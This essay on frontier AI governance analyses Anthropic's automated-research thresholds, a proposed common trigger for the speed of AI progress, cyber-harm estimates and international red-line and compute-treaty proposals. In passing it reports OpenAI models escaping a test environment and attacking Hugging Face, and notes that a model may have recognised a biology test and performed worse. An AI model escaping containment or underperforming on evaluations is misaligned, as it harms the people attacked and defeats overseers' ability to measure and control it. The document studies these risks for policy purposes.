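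Most changes to the trigger seem to reflect what Anthropic had learned. The 2024 threshold referred to the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, which might belong to a competitor that keeps its figures secret. Distinguishing faster progress from more productive researchers removed an ambiguity. The July revision narrowed the threshold, but Anthropic gave a reason for the change, and four months later it declared that it had met even the narrower version. A law based on the 2023 self-copying threshold would have required safeguards that Anthropic, at least, later considered unnecessary.

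Anthropic's removal of the entry-level researcher threshold is much harder to defend as learning from experience. The company dropped the threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that its model had met it, and replaced it with a much higher one. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it has not added any for AI research.

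The weaker consequences are the best evidence for the sceptical reading. Anthropic justified them by what competitors might do, not by a discovery about how dangerous automated research is. That reason would apply to any unilateral promise to stop, however well worded, but not to a rule that binds every developer. Anthropic accepts this, and writes in its policy that outside bodies overseeing all the relevant companies would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

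There is therefore a stronger case for fixing in law what happens when a threshold is met than for fixing how the threshold is measured. A legislature could require a developer that passes a threshold to satisfy an outside party before continuing, and let a regulator revise how the threshold is measured. SB 53 instead holds companies to their own frameworks, so Anthropic could comply fully after 10 November without delaying anything, because its framework no longer required a delay.

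Measurement would remain a problem for any regulator. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The fullest evidence about Anthropic came from inside the company, which decided whether to admit METR and how much of its evidence the public could read. Anthropic made the declaration in a securities filing, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, which may explain why it told investors before it had published a safety report on the subject.

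## One number for every company: a proposed limit on the speed of AI progress

A law covering every developer would need a trigger that works for all of them. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues looked for one by asking what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in effect already accepted. They propose that a company crosses the line when a model makes AI progress run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

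The figure of five comes from OpenAI's "Critical" level. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is easier to reach, and Google DeepMind's "substantially" faster pace could mean almost any number. A company can hardly object to a common limit looser than its own, and any company may keep a stricter one. But the limit is only a trigger, and Anterola and colleagues do not name a body to apply it or a penalty for crossing it.

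### From test scores to a ratio

Anterola and colleagues measure speed with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical fit places each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. A model can therefore have an index score even if it has taken only some of the benchmarks, and new benchmarks can be added as models master the old ones. The units are arbitrary. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

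A company's recent rate of progress is the gain in score between two of its leading models, divided by the time between their releases:

rate = (new score − earlier score) ÷ years between releases

The regulator would divide this by a baseline, the slope of the company's scores over a fixed earlier period. The company has crossed the line if the result is 5 or more and the two models came out at least three months apart. If the company releases models more often, the regulator would compare the new model with the latest leading model that is at least three months older. The baseline period has to stay fixed, because a company that kept accelerating would otherwise keep raising its own baseline and might never cross the line.

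Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April 2026. They read the scores off a chart in the model's system card, the document that reports its abilities and risks. Mythos Preview scored 161. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they went back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

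For the baseline, they used the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rate of 16.4 points a year over 357 days. Anthropic's more recent gain was also 16 points but took 134 days, so the ratio is 357 ÷ 134, or 2.66, well below 5. To reach a ratio of 5, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

### Twice the speed for a year, or five times for a quarter

A fivefold rate produces the same extra progress as Anthropic's twofold one if it lasts a quarter as long. The extra progress equals the multiple minus one, times the baseline rate, times the duration. At a baseline of 16.4 points a year, a company moving at twice the trend gains 32.8 points in a year, 16.4 more than the trend. At five times the trend, it gains 20.5 points in three months instead of 4.1, again 16.4 more. Either way, it ends up one year ahead of the trend. Anterola and colleagues show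 that the result also holds if capability grows exponentially, but it depends on their reading of OpenAI's "several months" as three.

A company can still meet one trigger without meeting the other. One that progressed at four times the trend rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times the amount in either example, without reaching the fivefold line. A limit on the total lead over the trend would catch this company, and seems closer to what the comparison is meant to measure. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic declared its own threshold met, but a ratio near 2 is far below the common threshold.

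### How much the answer depends on the choices

| Comparison | Recent rate | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, as proposed | 43.6 | 16.4 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a window of 61 days | 53.9 | 16.4 | 3.29 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, trend through Opus 4.6 as the baseline | 43.6 | 13.6 | 3.20 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, hypothetical baseline from before April 2024 | 43.6 | 8.6 | 5.06 |

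The second row shows the variant that Anterola and colleagues calculate without the three-month rule. The third row's baseline comes from a later Anthropic system card, which a commenter quotes under *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Mythos. According to the same quotation, Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the older trend.

The last row is a thought experiment showing how the choice of baseline years could determine whether a model crosses the line. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether the baseline should cover 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If Anthropic's earlier pace had been slower by the same proportion, the baseline would be 8.6 points a year and Mythos Preview would just have crossed the line. However,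 Anthropic's own models may not have followed the industry's pattern, and Epoch AI's data reach back only to March 2022, so most of the longer period has no scores.

Errors in reading the chart matter less if the limit is fivefold. If all four scores were off by one point in the directions that change the ratio most, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4. With two-point errors, it could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4. Anthropic did a similar calculation in the Mythos Preview system card, fitting one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the first line ended. The error bars on Mythos Preview's score were large because few benchmarks were hard enough to place it precisely.

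All of these figures are below 5, but some are above 2 and others are below it. The fivefold line produced a clear result mainly because the model was far below it.

A more basic objection is that the Mythos calculation assumes units of constant size, like degrees Celsius. It treats the 16 points from 122 to 138 as the same amount of progress as the 16 points from 145 to 161, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such units. Converting the whole scale to a different unit, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, would leave the ratio at 2.66. But no one knows whether points near the top of the scale represent larger or smaller improvements than points lower down. If they represent larger ones, the true acceleration was greater than 2.66, and if smaller, it was less.

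The choice of measure can change the answer even more than the choice of dates. Epoch AI examined four measures in April and found that progress on three of them sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The three measures that sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where companies can train their models intensively because software can check the answers. Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate because several curves fitted the data about equally well.

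A measure from the first stage of training would have given a much more alarming result. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculate that since early 2026 OpenAI's models have been improving 7.1 times as fast as before at predicting code they have not seen. If the common rule had used this measure, OpenAI would have exceeded the fivefold rate.

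Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, as a shared basis for comparing companies. Developers would agree on limits and not pass them until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that a simple comparison would be unfair, because Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word, which lowers the error per token. Kaplan notes that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same prediction error but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the baseline rate in the Mythos calculation, that 22-point gap is about 16 months of progress.

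According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR published a note on 5 December with a hypothesis that the two kinds of measure might disagree because models differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone tests this, a regulator has no obvious reason to prefer one measure to the other.

### Late measurements and uncertain causes

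Like other measures based on benchmark scores, the ratio describes past research. Any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from older models. Anterola and colleagues think this makes the threshold conservative and so easier for companies to accept, but it is a serious weakness in a warning system. If progress ran at five times the trend for three months, fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress would happen before the rule applied.

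A company could also stay under the limit by delaying a release. Suppose Mythos Preview had scored 176, for a ratio of about 5.2. If Anthropic had waited another 30 days to release it, the same gain would have been spread over 164 days and the ratio would have fallen to 4.2. During that time, the company could have used the model internally to build its successor, which is what the rule is supposed to detect. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models from when they became available inside the company, but these dates are often secret. They suggest outside audits if companies start delaying releases.

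The proposed wording also requires that a *model* cause the acceleration, and the formula cannot show this. Anthropic's slope had more than doubled on some fits, but the company concluded that AI was not the main reason. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had received little help from the models of the time. Anthropic admitted that these interviews were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public.

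The later acceleration at Anthropic is disputed too. METR attributes most of it to AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) answers that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps the same training method reached Anthropic later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the data quite well. OpenAI's sudden improvement in prediction has a rival explanation as well. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the company fixed long-standing problems with its training and applied two years of human research at once. These are short comments on limited public data, and none rules out a large contribution from AI, but the formula would give the same ratio whichever explanation was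 right.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. If the index sped up but this data showed no change in the computing budget or AI's share of the research, a regulator could look for another cause.

Anterola and colleagues argue that the cause need not be settled first, because faster progress increases other risks whatever produces it. This is a good reason to start an inspection, since defenders have less time to prepare. It is a weaker reason to restrict automated research, which might have had nothing to do with the acceleration.

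### A cyber estimate of $67.9 billion

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from the harm instead of the rate of progress. They estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. For example, they assume 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large organisations, each costing $4 million if it succeeds. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed:

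5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. The estimated extra harm from ten kinds of attack adds up to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model. The paper compares this with the $1 billion of property damage in the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk, though it acknowledges that those laws refer to a single incident and its own figure is a yearly total.

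The estimate is 68 times the reference, but the same calculation gives high figures for other models too. GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack twice in ten attempts, would add $55.9 billion, and a model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion. Most of the total comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes, where the calculation assumes that AI helps even if it cannot break into a well-run network. All three models would therefore exceed a $1 billion limit. To meet the limit, Anthropic would have to cut exposure to Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of the public level, and the developer of the model with no successes would have to cut exposure to about 2%.

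The calculated harm varies much more with how a model is released. With safety filters, the added harm from Mythos Preview falls to $39.3 billion, and with access only for vetted customers it falls to $0.32 billion. But these differences come from assumptions about how well filters and vetting work, for which Anterola and colleagues cite no measurements.

They acknowledge weaknesses in the other inputs. They scaled everything to an estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that their total would match that estimate. Applying that interval alone turns the $67.9 billion into a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. They also assumed that defenders get no benefit from AI. A second method of estimating the chance of a successful network attack gave 8.4% instead of 60%,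 and they did not resolve the difference. They warn against using the figures to decide on releases, so a regulator who did so would be responsible for the false precision.

The proposal's actual cyber trigger applies once a model completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, and does not use the dollar figure. No model had done this before 2026. The trigger would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. A good argument for setting the same threshold for every company is that, under the companies' own policies, OpenAI's weaker model triggered extra safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for its stronger model to cross.

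The trigger still needs work. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the matter. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. The result also depends on the number of attempts, though they do say testers should fix that number in advance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but an 8% chance of failing all fifty.

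### The difference between 1.97 and 2

They found no number they could defend for biology. The tests that companies share cover only parts of the problem, and models have already mastered some of those tests. Large, sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that nobody can check an estimate against past attacks, whereas for cybercrime there are breach reports and records of losses.

The closest thing to a full test is a trial in which Anthropic compared people working with and without a model's help. Anthropic set its threshold for concern in advance, at a twofold improvement in scores. Scores improved 1.82-fold with Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, just below the threshold. (The 1.97 that METR calculated for the speed of Anthropic's research is unrelated.) Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

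These trials were small, and their results were reported without confidence intervals. Suppose the standard error on the 1.97 was 0.2, which would be quite precise for a small trial. On the trial's evidence alone, there would be about a 44% chance that the true improvement was above 2. If a rule treated 1.97 as safe and 2.00 as dangerous, the outcome would depend mostly on chance. The apparent decline with Opus 4.6 may also have been chance, or the model may have recognised the test and performed worse. The measurement was too imprecise to show which side of 2 the model was on, but that doesn't make 2 a bad threshold.

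### When a number adds accountability

An exact limit is not in itself false precision. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is useful because drivers know it in advance and the police can measure speed to within a few kilometres an hour, even though driving at 101 is about as safe as driving at 99. Legislators could similarly adopt a fivefold limit on AI progress without claiming to know that 4.9 is safe. Officials would be guilty of false precision if they treated a measurement as more exact than it is, or presented a limit they had chosen as the result of a risk calculation.

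A number makes a company more accountable if outsiders can repeat the measurement and if other reasonable choices would lead to the same verdict. The Mythos calculation partly meets these conditions. Anyone with the chart can do the arithmetic, but Anthropic produced the scores with its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check them. The conclusion that the ratio was below 5 holds under nearly all the alternatives, but a conclusion about a twofold limit would not. The $67.9 billion estimate is easy to reproduce because Anterola and colleagues publish every input, but the inputs are largely their own assumptions.

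Regulators could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand how to treat close cases. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence. A law could require this of every company by counting a model as over the line whenever the line falls within the measurement's margin of error. Opus 4.5 would probably have counted as over the line. Companies would then have a reason to pay for larger trials, since a narrower margin could clear their models, but some harmless models would face restrictions until better evidence was available.

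When the risk itself is uncertain, reporting it in broad bands is more honest than giving a single figure. The EU's code of practice requires developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is for AI. Engineers can put probabilities on failures in a nuclear plant because they can list most of the ways it can fail, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model. One of the methods Jackson and colleagues review is to report risk in bands, along with the assumptions behind them.

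A numerical threshold for the speed of progress is probably best used to trigger an outside inspection of a company. A ratio of 2 is too uncertain to justify a ban, but it is reason enough to send in inspectors, who could check the unpublished scores, establish when each model was first used and ask what caused the acceleration. Waiting for a ratio of 5 would give a clearer result, but outsiders would learn about the acceleration only after most of it had happened.

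## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the case for international prohibitions

A limit that binds companies in only one country can give foreign rivals an advantage, so supporters of red lines have asked governments to agree on them jointly. The request grew in eighteen months from a statement by scientists in Beijing to a campaign at the United Nations.

### From Beijing to the General Assembly

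The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) on 10 and 11 March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. The signatories recalled that scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear war during the Cold War, and offered a "non-exhaustive" list of red lines for AI. For example, AI systems should not unduly increase their own power or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

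The red line against AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" is the one relevant to automated research. The signatories applied it to the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers a model that designs its successor, even if the model does not change itself. On the second day, they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who did not have to commit to anything. The officials responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

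The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance nonprofit) and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch. The list has since grown to more than 300, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state or ministers. Senator Scott Wiener signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. About 90 organisations have also signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

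The signatories want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In their FAQ, the organisers describe a more modest goal for the same date, which governments could meet by agreeing to start negotiations. The General Assembly could pass a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or ministers from willing countries could announce talks on a binding treaty.

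The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some of its examples restrict what people may do with AI, such as using it for mass surveillance or letting it launch nuclear weapons, and others restrict what AI systems may be able to do. One would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". This is looser than the Beijing wording because it drops the requirement for human *assistance*. A company whose AI did all the research while a manager approved each project would have crossed the Beijing line, but could argue that it respected the newer one.

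Because the Call leaves the lines open, human rights groups can sign alongside people who fear human extinction, but readers can't tell from a signature which line the signatory wants. The organisers report that weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety came up independently at every workshop they held. One campaign convened all the workshops, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. People can also agree that loss of control is unacceptable without agreeing on what a developer must stop doing.

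### The argument for prohibition

Supporters start from harms that nobody can undo. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter AI behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. Once an engineered pathogen spreads, punishing the people responsible does not contain it, so someone has to decide beforehand what is forbidden. This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not by itself favour a bright line, because a licensing authority also acts early and can weigh the evidence case by case, as nuclear regulators do. The argument also fits only some of the campaign's examples, since someone defrauded by an AI posing as a relative may at least get the money back.

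The case for a bright line in particular rests more on what rival governments can agree on. The campaign calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" among states, since even hostile governments want to avoid a pandemic. In November 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts. That agreement shows that even intense rivals can accept a short, simple prohibition. But it required little of either country, since neither leader wanted to hand launch decisions to software and the promise involved no inspections. A ban on self-improving AI would require the leading country to give up what may be its greatest advantage. The concern exists on both sides, and China's main AI standards body has warned that recursive self-improvement could outrun human control, but it is much harder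 for rivals to agree on a sacrifice than to share a concern.

A public line should also be harder to abandon when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic, the company with the most detailed promises, has a mixed record. In February 2026 it dropped its lower threshold for automated research and, citing competition, weakened what would follow from the higher one. But according to the campaign, it refused in early 2026 to drop restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Keeping those restrictions put one contract at risk, whereas stopping at a research threshold could have made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. An agreement that also bound its competitors would remove most of that second risk.

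Governments also come under pressure and sometimes leave treaties. Finland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in January 2026 because it wanted landmines for defence against Russia. Eight months later, its president helped launch an international appeal for control of frontier AI. A treaty makes it harder for a government to change course, since the government must give notice and explain itself to its allies, but a country that believes its security is at stake can still withdraw.

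The last advantage supporters claim is that anyone can recognise a breach, but this depends heavily on the wording. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, and OpenAI had not released them. Whether a site that hosts AI models is critical infrastructure is also debatable. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the most serious AI incident of the summer did not cross any red line.

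The essay on the OECD's site suggests that negotiators sharpen such wording by describing behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then using test cases to narrow the area between them. This method should suit self-replication better than "power-seeking", because copying involves actions that an observer can identify. Once the line is clear, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross it.

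The essay concedes that developers of many current language models "probably cannot" show that their systems will stay within the red lines. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to guarantee their behaviour, and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. If governments strictly required proof, they would have to withdraw products already in everyday use. The essay accepts this and compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator who cannot show that a plant is safe may not run it. Most governments would probably settle for weaker evidence, such as passing an agreed set of tests. They would then have to agree on the tests as well as the line, which would make a short list of prohibitions less simple.

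### What arms control measures

A prohibition must also cover something that inspectors can detect before the harm occurs. A treaty against "any AI that could cause human extinction" fails this test, because a breach would become certain only after the extinction, too late for enforcement. Company lawyers could also exploit the vague wording to follow the text while defeating its purpose. The usual remedy is to ban measurable precursors, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate, acquire resources or deceive systematically.

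Advocates of international AI prohibitions often cite exact figures from nuclear arms control: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg a distance of 300 km. These figures are real, but none of them is the point at which a treaty prohibits something.

The first two are what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors use them for planning, and aim to notice in good time if that much material goes missing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them at all, and leaves the quantities to the inspectors. Such a country may not make a bomb even from 7 kg of plutonium, which is less than a significant quantity. But Japan lawfully keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its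 territory under inspection, over a thousand times the significant quantity.

The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. Members normally refuse to sell missiles above those limits but can still build their own. The ban on nuclear tests of any yield, another often cited example, comes from a 1996 treaty that has never entered into force.

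The argument for measurable precursors still holds after this correction, but in a different form. The nuclear system has a broad prohibition, and inspectors use precise quantities to decide where to look. AI law could work the same way. A treaty might forbid AI that escapes human control, and inspectors might use training compute or the speed of a company's progress to decide which developers to visit.

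The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 combines the two even more closely. It bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, and it lists known agents and precursors that companies must declare. The ban also covers chemicals missing from the lists, including any invented after the treaty was written. Inspectors have since overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 also bans weapons by purpose but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while belonging to it. The campaign cites both conventions as proof that rivals can cooperate, but only the chemical one provides much evidence about whether they will comply.

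Even the better precedent applies imperfectly to AI. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability has been falling about sixfold a year. Chemical weapons also had limited military value by the 1990s, so states gave up little by destroying them. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years, just as people have begun to recommend them as models for AI. Some analysts find the comparison useful for thinking about competition between states, while others think it distracts from what is new about AI.

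The campaign's most encouraging precedents may be the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which middle-sized countries concluded without the largest military powers. Countries that joined the Mine Ban Treaty had their own landmines to destroy, but most countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain. A similar treaty on AI would therefore not affect the leading models unless its members used their power as customers, for instance by refusing to buy or allow models that had not passed inspection.

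### What twenty jurisdictions already prohibit

Countries that wanted to lead an effort to agree international prohibitions would find little in their own laws to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined rules on general-purpose AI in places without a frontier developer, including the European Union, Brazil, India and Japan. By 30 July 2026 these jurisdictions had written 127 prohibitions, some of them in guidance or in bills that had not passed. Ninety concerned a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses were legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities, or about five across all twenty jurisdictions.

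None of the 127 specified a capability level at which it would take effect. Only one dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none dealt with offensive cyber capability. On loss of control, the wording varied so much that it would be hard to combine in negotiations. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. The Australian state of New South Wales wants limits on self-replication and a working off switch, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.

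Enforcement was weak too. More than half of the prohibitions (56%) did not specify how anyone would detect a breach. Of the rest, only 14% (about eight of all 127 prohibitions) assigned detection to someone other than the regulated organisation. The strictest bans did worst, with 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions including no means of detection.

One of the study's authors works at The Future Society, which helps run the campaign, so a finding this discouraging for the campaign deserves some trust. But the counts leave out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, and military and national-security rules, where a government would be most likely to ban weapons-related AI. The study also counted each section of a law once, regardless of its importance.

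An agreement on prohibited uses is therefore much closer than one on capabilities. Negotiators could draw on existing laws to write a text covering child abuse images, manipulation and perhaps surveillance. This would be worth having, but it would not slow automated AI research, which can take place entirely inside a company without any prohibited use. The danger is that governments sign the text, announce that they have agreed on red lines, and postpone limits on capabilities.

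These countries have few capability rules, but they wouldn't necessarily oppose them. A government with no frontier developer has had little reason to write them, and countries agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without each first banning nuclear weapons at home. But with so few existing rules to draw on, diplomats would have to write the thresholds, tests and monitoring rules from scratch, which takes longer than the fifteen months the campaign allowed.

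### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The organisers had hoped the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce clear and verifiable red lines. Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that the General Assembly had created the Dialogue for discussion and the exchange of experience, so it was not a negotiation.

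Many participants talked about red lines, but they often meant something other than capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, made red lines one of four priorities and used the term for human rights and for keeping people in charge of decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He put common standards for frontier systems under a separate heading, safety. *Drawing the Line* (2026), published a few days earlier by the advocacy group Global Partners Digital, similarly presented red lines as an application of existing human rights law, with biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing as examples.

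Global Partners Digital wanted the official outcome to include red lines. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a civil society report that called for named prohibitions, including one on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. But red lines were not among the four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs found, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as the promise of AI for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

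Governments moved faster after that summer's escapes from AI companies' test environments. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal acknowledged AI's potential benefits but warned of serious risks and mentioned recent incidents of this kind. By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

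A week later American policy took a different direction when AI executives, after a meeting at the White House, signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). On 9 November governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026). A promise to test for a capability is useful groundwork for a red line, but it leaves open what a company must do if the test finds that capability.

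At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that talks on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons were urgent (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). For frontier AI, he asked for common baselines and ways to verify risks, which fall short of a list of prohibitions.

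With less than a month left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline as the signatories wrote it. No international agreement sets operational limits on AI capabilities, let alone enforces them. A group of ministers could in theory still meet the modest version by announcing treaty talks, but the September appeal and the Paris pledges stopped short of that. Guterres's timetable runs to November 2027, and the second Global Dialogue will not meet until May of that year.

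Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis. Events since July partly support this. Incidents that killed nobody persuaded more than twenty leaders to call for compulsory testing, something the Geneva meeting had not achieved. The leaders still did not name a capability that no company may build.

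## A draft treaty that caps training compute, and whether it could be enforced

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. They don't expect governments to adopt the text soon, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with declarations and exchanges of information.

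Article I bans artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article II also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so that no one has to wait for proof.

### What Articles IV to IX would forbid

Article IV limits training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
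|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The treaty would make it illegal to exceed its ceiling of 10²⁴, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling. People could keep using these models. Many of them have public files that nobody can recall, so the treaty limits how much further training anyone may give them. For a training run in the middle band, the developer must show inspectors all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Self-driving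 cars, medical technology and similar uses could get exemptions.

Article V covers chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility, though they would still own it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters over the limit. Sixteen H100s working efficiently take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a cluster within the limit could not easily break the ban on large training runs.

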